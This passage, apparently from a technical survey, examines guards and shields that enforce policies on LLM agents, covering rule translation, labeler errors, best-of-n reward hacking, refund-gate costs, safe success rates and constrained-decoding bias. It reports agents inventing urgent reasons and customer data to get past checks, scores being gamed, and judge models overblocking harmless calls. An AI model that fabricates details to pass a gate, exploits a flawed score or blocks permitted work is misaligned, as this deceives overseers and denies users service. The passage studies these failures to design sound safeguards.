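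Automatic translation can at least cover more of a long policy. Hong and colleagues prepared an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the same policy into Cedar, the access-policy language that OpenShell is adopting. A program checked the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second language model judged whether they matched the original text.

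Mondl and colleagues applied the generated rules to recorded runs that had already passed the 23 handwritten checks. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even though the tasks contained no attempt to break the policy. Either the agent nearly always skipped a required step, or the generated rules were too strict. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

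The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. Both rules depend on what happened earlier in the run, and Cedar keeps no history of its own. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict rules lead developers to turn protections off entirely.

A learned score can sometimes catch a harmful call that no rule mentions, because the call may resemble other harmful calls. But the training labels can have gaps too. Anand and colleagues found one in SOP-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up a patient's details and then registers the patient. The benchmark's scoring program ignored the arguments of the registration call. Of the unshielded Qwen3's runs that the program counted as successful, 68% contained registration details that contradicted the look-ups. A score trained on these labels would rate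 invented details as acceptable.

### Which rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety and security of agents. They found that 61% state no requirements and 24% state only goals with undefined terms. Only 9% contain requirements that a program could plausibly verify, and the rest are unclear.

They then examined three detailed policies and asked which requirements a program could enforce without a language model's judgment:

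| Policy | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Simple checks, such as comparing the customer's number with the ticket owner's, would cover 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five needed temporal logic or tracking of where information flows.

The 74% figure is probably higher than an ordinary company would find for its own policies. Hong and colleagues chose two of these benchmarks because their rules were unusually precise, and most of the medical policy was written by a language model that had been asked for verifiable rules. A programmer may also lack the knowledge needed to implement an enforceable rule. For ten of the medical requirements, the researchers would have needed an expert to list facts such as the right dosage units for each drug.

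Hong and colleagues couldn't enforce four kinds of requirements: the agent's tone, a ban on invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and rules that rely on common sense. One airline rule, for example, tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but does not define an explicit request. They suggest a replacement that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "you owe me for the delay".

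*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for which instructions to turn into checks. A program must be able to decide whether the agent has complied, and a lasting record must provide the evidence. The requirement must matter at the boundary between two stages of the task, and deleting the original sentence must not lose any of its meaning. An instruction that fails any of these conditions stays in the prompt. One that depends on "good reason" fails the first, because a program can't decide whether the agent had one.

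Vague rules cause a different problem for learned guidance because they can lead to contradictory training labels. Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions in one benchmark about whether a sales lead should count as qualified given recent discussions. In one task the agent was supposed to refuse for privacy reasons, and in the other it was supposed to answer. A model trained on such labels would give these questions a score between the two, and a developer couldn't tell whether that score meant moderate risk or disagreement among annotators.

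### When the labeler misreads the facts

MENTOR's labeler reads the user's request and any free-text tool results. For each tool result, it picks one label from a short list or none. Anand and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only the labeler. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent passed three runs out of three:

| Labeler | Video game, Qwen3 | Video game, Gemma 4 | Retail, Qwen3 | Retail, Gemma 4 |
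|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained as a labeler | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, untrained | 2% | 9% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 2% | 5% | 44% | 28% |

On the video game tasks, agents did far worse with a shield that relied on untrained labelers than with no shield. Without a shield, the same agents passed all five runs on 23% to 44% of tasks. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference, perhaps because the rules there depend less on free text. The paper reports how often the agents succeeded but not how often each labeler was wrong, so it doesn't show how many labeling errors a shield can tolerate.

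A small model can learn the job. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained on labels from GPT-4.1, was tested on a family of tasks left out of its training. It outperformed Qwen3.6, which is almost seven times its size but had not had this training.

Judge models, which read the rules and the facts together, can fail just as completely. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, an agent had to book a flight, and the policy required confirmation before any change to the booking database. The judge model DynaGuard applied this rule to everything and blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple look-ups, so the agent never booked the flight.

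### Steering into the flaws of a score

Choosing the best-scoring of several calls makes an agent safer only if high scores go to safe calls. The earlier example had eight proposals and a score that always ranked safe calls higher, which reduced the chance of an unsafe call from 30% to 0.007%. Now suppose that 1% of proposals are unsafe calls that the score mistakenly ranks above everything else. Another 29% are unsafe calls that it correctly ranks below the safe ones. The best-scoring of n independent proposals is unsafe with probability

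1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.29ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance that at least one proposal exploits the flaw, and the last gives the chance that all of them are unsafe in the ordinary way.

| Proposals | Chance of an unsafe call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 10.4% |
| 4 | 4.6% |
| 8 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Having more proposals to choose from helps, up to four. Beyond that, the program mostly finds more calls that score higher than they should. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score would think the results were steadily improving.

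Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n selection meets, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem also covers exponential reweighting.

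Since there is at most one turning point, a program can search for it. A method called HedgeTune does this using examples that have both the flawed score and a trusted one. A shop could have supervisors supply the trusted scores, but if no example exploits the flaw, the search will recommend a strength that is too high.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that misleadingly high scores come from outputs unlike the reward model's training data, so it discounts the scores of such outputs. In its experiments, results kept improving as the number of samples grew, while ordinary best-of-n selection improved at first and then declined.

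### Rule 3 with a fallible labeler

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests for the large refunds that rule 3 allows only for a good reason. A labeler reads each message and estimates the probability that the reason is good. Supervisors have checked its estimates and found them accurate on average. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Score | Requests | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
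|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 588 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 12 | 88 |

With a cutoff at 0.5, the labeler mislabels 52 good reasons and 52 bad ones, an error rate of 10.4%. Suppose also that without a gate, the agent would grant 95% of requests regardless of the reason. A hard gate then blocks 49 good refunds and lets 49 bad ones through.

A soft penalty can use the same score. Refusing a refund can't break rule 3, so its value is 1, while the value of a refund is its score s. Exponential reweighting then multiplies the odds of a refund by e^(−λ(1 − s)).

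To compare the methods, suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop $300, a wrongful refusal costs $100 in lost business, and a review by a member of staff costs $15. The refusals below include the 40 good requests that the agent turns down on its own:

| Method | Wrongful refunds | Wrongful refusals | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 190 | 40 | 0 | $61,000 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 49 | 89 | 0 | $24,000 |
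| Soft penalty, λ = 5 | 92 | 83 | 0 | $36,000 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 8 | 53 | 114 | 0 | $27,000 |
| Ask a person about scores of 0.40 and 0.80 | 11 | 51 | 285 | $13,000 |
| Ask a person about every refund | 0 | 40 | 950 | $18,000 |

The cutoff works better than the soft penalty here. At λ = 8, the penalty lets through slightly more bad refunds and refuses 25 more good requests, because it randomly gives different answers to customers with the same score.

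The soft penalty does better than the cutoff if the agent has useful information that the labeler lacks, such as the order record. Suppose the agent, left alone, would still grant 95% of good requests but only half of the bad ones. With λ = 5, wrongful refunds then fall to 20 and wrongful refusals stay at 83. The cutoff produces 26 wrongful refunds and 89 wrongful refusals.

But with a penalty, the agent's opinion still affects the decision, so customers can gain wrongful refunds by persuading the agent. If customers with bad reasons talk the agent into granting their requests 99.9% of the time, wrongful refunds at λ = 8 rise from 53 to 146. With the cutoff they rise only from 49 to 52, because persuading the agent doesn't change what the cutoff blocks.

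At score s, a refund has an expected cost of $300 × (1 − s) and a refusal has an expected cost of $100 × s. Asking a person to review the case costs $15, so it is worthwhile when both expected costs are above $15, which is true for scores between 0.15 and 0.95. At 0.80, the cheaper automatic decision is a refund, with an expected cost of $60. At 0.40, it is a refusal, with an expected cost of $40. A review is worthwhile in both cases. At 0.98, a refund has an expected cost of $6, which is less than the cost of a review.

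The table assumes that reviewers are always right. If they were wrong one time in ten, a review would cost $29 at a score of 0.80 and $37 at 0.40, including the cost of their errors. Asking would still be better, though only slightly at 0.40.

A gate also has to resist repeated attempts. The cutoff lets through 26% of bad requests. If the agent could reword its reason after each refusal and get a fresh, independent verdict, 78% would pass within five attempts. Agents do try this. In MENTOR's travel tests, they invented urgent reasons. MENTOR accepts an urgent reason only if it appeared in the user's original request. Similarly, the shop could have the labeler judge the customer's own message once and keep that verdict.

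### Is a shield only as reliable as its labeler?

In rule 3, the formula adds almost nothing to the labeler's verdict. If the labeler accepts a bad reason, the shield always permits the refund. A critic could say this shield is just a judge model with extra notation, and that calling it formal gives false confidence. The video game results support this view, since the rules were the same in every test and the shield was excellent or harmful depending on the labeler.

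The main reply is that the labeler's errors can affect only the facts it supplies. Even a labeler that misjudges every refund request can't make the shield let the agent open an order before verification, as long as the result of `verify_customer` comes from the database, not the labeler. With a single score for the whole run, an error about one request can affect others, so a persuasive message about a broken camera might also raise the score of an unrelated call.

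Developers can also test a named fact separately. To check whether a labeler recognizes failed verifications, they can collect the messages the tool returns and compare the labels with the database. If the labeler gets all 299 randomly chosen cases right, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A whole-run score is harder to test, because each case is an entire conversation and a wrong score does not show what the model got wrong. Developers can replace a labeler that fails the test without changing the rules, as Anand and colleagues did.

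This reply works for facts that have a right answer. But supervisors may disagree about what counts as a good reason, and then there is no reliable answer to test the labeler against. The shop can split "good reason" into narrower facts, such as whether the customer reports damage, whether a photo shows it and whether the complaint came within 30 days. Each is easier to test, but a labeler that misreads each of the three 3% of the time, independently, will get at least one wrong in about 9% of cases. The narrower rule will also refuse some customers whose reasons a supervisor would have accepted.

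A test covers only messages like those in the sample, and a fraudster will look for others. Both a labeler and a learned score are vulnerable to this, but with named facts the shop can see which fact the fraudster is faking. If fake photos start getting through, it can retrain the photo check or send photos to a person, without changing the rest of the system.

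## Whether a constrained agent still completes its task

The refund agent can keep all three rules and meet its obligation by handing every request to a person. A shield built from those formulas would never block it, but the shop would be paying for an agent that resolves no requests itself. If we counted only violations, this agent would get a perfect score. The safe success rate avoids this by counting only tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

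A guard can push this rate up or down. Suppose an unguarded agent completes a share S of its tasks safely and a share U unsafely. The guard stops every violation but also wrongly interrupts a share f of the safe runs. If the agent recovers from an interruption with probability r, and tasks that failed before still fail, the new safe success rate is

S(1 − f) + r(U + fS)

With S at 55%, U at 25% and f at 10%, the rate rises to 65% if the agent recovers half the time and falls to 53% if it recovers one time in ten. The break-even recovery rate is 18%. Enforcement therefore requires few false alarms and an agent that can find another way to complete the task. Two studies on the same benchmark reached very different results.

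### Blocking without safe completion

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 2,970 runs of tau-bench's airline and retail tasks with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, the agent called tools directly. In Triad, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each call before it ran. Triad-Safety added the policy to the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer gave a reason for each rejection, and the agent could revise the call, but after three rejections the last proposed call ran anyway.

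The reviewer intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet the safe success rate stayed under 5% in most settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed, baseline | Completed safely, baseline | Completed, Triad-Safety | Completed safely, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
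| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarize this finding as showing that enforcement reduces safe success, and they rate the evidence Very Low because nobody has replicated it. But the table doesn't show a reduction. Safe success was already near zero without a reviewer and rose slightly with one in three of the four settings. The problem was that the reviewer turned hardly any unsafe successes into safe ones.

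Much of the trouble came from invented data. Some calls technically passed a check, such as looking up the customer first, but used details the customer had never given. The audit found invented data in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The reviewer had instructions to approve every customer look-up, since the agent needs look-ups to identify anyone, so the 94% interception rate probably leaves out many of these violations. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that invent credentials because the guard has blocked the honest route. But GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in every retail task it completed without a reviewer, so it broke rules even without being blocked.

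Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. A shield could enforce this with a simple comparison, though they did not test it.

They also report that the agents rarely recovered from a block, with success rates afterwards between 21% and near zero. These figures are hard to interpret without the success rate of runs that had no block. Across both reviewed versions, the agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they met neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7% when they met only rejections. They completed 13.1% when they met only tool errors and 7.7% when they met both. Rejections alone therefore lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B's lowest figure in retail, zero, is based on only three safety rejections.

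Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refusal puts an agent in a situation it rarely met in training, so its later mistakes compound. The small gap between 21.3% and 18.7% is weak evidence for this. These agents mostly failed because they were bad at the tasks. More retries would not have helped, because only 28 runs reached the limit of three rejections, and in those the reviewer gave the same reason each time.

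### Higher success under enforcement

Kamath and colleagues found the opposite with Agent-C. Under enforcement, task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. (Weighting the results below by the number of tasks gives lower levels, 66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%, but similar gains.) Their measure counts a task only if the agent also followed the policy, so it is a safe success rate:

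| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, retail | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 12.0% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | – | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | – | – | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |
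| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | – | – | 43.5% |

The increase doesn't prove that agents finish more tasks under enforcement. A run that reaches the right result after breaking a rule scores zero, so a guard can raise the score by making the same run comply. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of the ordinary retail tasks, which is more than enough to account for its four-point gain there. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agents completed regardless of the rules. Still, the purpose of a guard for the shop is to turn unsafe successes into safe ones, which Triad-Safety failed to do.

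### Testing the explanations

Sah and colleagues used fairly small models and suggest that larger ones may recover better. But Qwen3 8B, which is smaller than both of their models, gained 31 points on retail tasks with Agent-C. Size alone can't explain the conflict, although Qwen3 may be better at using tools than other models its size.

The kind of check greatly affects whether an agent still completes its task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges calls, like the reviewer in Triad-Safety, while AgentSpec applies written rules. Kamath and colleagues tested both with the same agents, setting each to reject a violating call and return an error message. On retail tasks with Qwen3 32B, DynaGuard raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 38% to 77% but cut safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. AgentSpec raised both measures. Under the formula above, a high rate of false alarms would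 produce results like DynaGuard's, and DynaGuard did block harmless look-ups in the MENTOR tests.

Agent-C also compares calls with the system's actual state, including who owns an order, so an invented identity would usually fail. It doesn't check who supplied the identity, so one that was guessed correctly or taken from someone else would pass. The experiments can't isolate the effect of this check because Agent-C differs from AgentSpec in several other ways, including its retries.

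The reviewer in *The Verifier Tax* explained its rejections and sometimes named the next step, so the poor results can't be due to a lack of feedback. Better feedback may still help, as MENTOR's advice on open obligations did.

Backtracking explains only a small part of Agent-C's success. When Kamath and colleagues made Qwen3 8B restart from the prompt after each violation, as a closed model must, safe success fell from 42.1% to 36.5% on retail tasks and from 39.3% to 36.7% on airline tasks. Both lower rates are still about three times the unguarded rate.

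The two studies also audit runs differently. Kamath and colleagues check runs against the same formalized policy that Agent-C enforces, so invented data that satisfies the formula counts as compliant. Sah and colleagues count any invented identifier as a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer in the Agent-C tests, while *The Verifier Tax* uses the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B, which may garble information the agent needs. No agent model appears in both studies, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the audit, the customer or the agent. Finding out would require an experiment that changes only the guard.

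### How masking distorts choices

A guard that rejects a finished call lets the model choose a different one, whereas masking tokens can force the model to make a call that follows the rules but doesn't help complete the task.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account because the credit card used for the purchase no longer exists. When choosing a tool, the model gives `refund` a probability of 0.9 and `hand_over` 0.1. After `refund`, it would name the PayPal account 99% of the time and the old card 1% of the time. After `hand_over`, it would write a valid call 90% of the time and otherwise leave out a required field.

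The mask allows `refund` because a refund to the original card would comply with rule 2. It then blocks the PayPal account, which leaves only the card. In 90% of such cases, the agent sends the money to a card that no longer works, so the customer gets nothing even though the agent breaks no rule.

The model's own distribution, restricted to compliant calls, is very different:

P(refund | compliant) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9%

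In the other 91% of cases, the agent would hand the customer to a person. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same effect for a grammar that allows 17 strings, all equally likely under the model. Only one starts with 0, but masking picks it half the time instead of one time in 17, because the first token is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

NADO's formula for learned guidance would produce this distribution token by token if its value function V gave the probability of a compliant ending instead of a safe one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call V the expected future grammaticality. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which steers text with rewards, compares this term to its own look-ahead. Masking replaces every V above zero with 1, so a 1% chance of a compliant ending counts as much as a 90% chance.

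### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to generate complete outputs and discard those that break the rule. This gives exactly the right distribution, but in the refund example only 9.9% of calls comply, so getting a compliant call takes about ten attempts on average. With a limit of five attempts, the agent would fail 59% of the time.

Most other methods estimate V. The algorithm by Park and colleagues starts with the same optimistic assumption as masking and lowers its estimates whenever a sample reaches a dead end. On code generation and structured language tasks, its outputs were often more probable under the model than those from masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the two methods differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token, while Park's algorithm returns to the beginning. The paper's own method goes back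 a random distance, usually to a recent token where the model's prediction was uncertain, which trades some accuracy for speed.

Later work pursues the same goal with other methods. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as preserving the relative probabilities of compliant outputs, so if one is twice as likely as another under the model, it should also be twice as likely under the constrained system. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) repeatedly revises samples until they approach the right distribution. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by proposing tokens, verifying them and resampling. *GrammarRL* (September 2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the complete output, so that it can adapt to the constraint.

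Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested a correction on function calls. It builds on sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several drafts in parallel, weights each by how much probability the mask left at each step, and then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of 100 drafts in the refund example, about 90 would start with `refund` and have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.9 in total. The other ten would start with `hand_over` and have a weight of 0.9 each, or 9 in total. Choosing by weight lowers the share of `refund` to the correct 9%.

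With only four drafts, however, there is a 66% chance that all start with `refund`, and weighting can't recover an option missing from every draft. Dang and colleagues therefore also look ahead by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough for an algorithm to compute how likely a compliant ending is after each possible token. Errors in this estimate can make the output less faithful to the language model, but the output still complies because the hard constraint still applies.

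The gains were modest. With 16 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the right function call in 71.6% of cases with the look-ahead and 69.7% with ordinary masking. On database queries, the look-ahead scored higher than masking with eight drafts (69.1% against 67.2%) but lower with a single draft (56.2% against 59.8%). These tests covered output formats, which the model mostly follows anyway. The distortion could be much larger for a rule like rule 2 when the customer presses the agent to break it, because the model may then give the compliant option very little probability.

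Ordinary masking also left about 5% of the JSON function calls invalid. It checks that the text can still be completed, but not that it can be completed within the 128-token limit. Dang and colleagues block any token that would make finishing within the limit impossible, and every output was then valid. The game for the locked order does the same with a limit of four calls.

### What guidance costs

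Learned guidance can also make an agent useless if its score measures only safety. Suppose a request takes 20 steps, and at each step the model hands it to a person with probability 1%. Handing over has a value of 1, because it ends the run without a violation, while carrying on has a value of 0.9 throughout. Exponential reweighting then has this effect:

| λ | Chance of handing over at each step | Requests the agent sees through |
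|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 58% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 24% |

Each shift is small, but the agent has the same incentive to give up 20 times. Game-playing agents steered away from harm lost nearly half their points, which suggests that the loss in performance can be large in practice. A score for finishing safely, like the one Nguyen and colleagues proposed for robots, removes this incentive.

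Guidance can also worsen output that needed no correction. On chat prompts that the base model already answered safely, Einbinder and colleagues found that the three soft or partly random methods sometimes made answers less safe as well as less helpful. Value-filtered decoding, which has a bound on needless interventions, caused no significant loss on these prompts. On prompts that the base model answered unsafely, it performed about as well as the other methods.

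### Time and computing

Masking adds little time to generation, but looking ahead adds much more. On one high-end graphics processor, Dang and colleagues measured 1.69 milliseconds per token without a constraint and 1.83 with ordinary masking, an increase of 8%. Learned look-ahead took 5.26 to 17.30 milliseconds, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, or 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation. Preparing the hidden Markov model also took two to five hours of processor time, once for each language model. Einbinder and colleagues found that their filter needs about as much computing as other steering methods.

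Reviewing every call with a language model takes more computation. In the study by Sah and colleagues, Triad-Safety used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. Some of the extra tokens go to the planner, which does no checking. Some runs used far more tokens than the average. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the average Triad run used 130,000 tokens, but one run in twenty used at least 355,000.

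In Agent-C's tests with Qwen3 8B, backtracking used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than re-prompting.

Dantas and colleagues list Agent-C among the systems with no published overhead, but Kamath and colleagues did time it. The table gives their averages for ordinary tasks with Qwen3 32B. The last column divides the time per task by the safe success rate, weighted by the number of retail and airline tasks, and is therefore approximate:

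| Guard | Seconds per task | Peak memory | Safe success | Minutes per safely completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 67.7 GB | 23% | 24 |
| AgentSpec | 409 | 67.7 GB | 38% | 18 |
| Agent-C | 480 | 69.7 GB | 48% | 17 |
| DynaGuard | 494 | 81.4 GB | 12% | 70 |

Agent-C makes each task take 44% longer, but the agent completes about twice as many tasks safely, so each safe completion takes less time than with no guard. Safe success rose by only a few points for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, so with the same overhead, each safe completion would not take less time. For a shop using such a model, the main benefit would be preventing violations.
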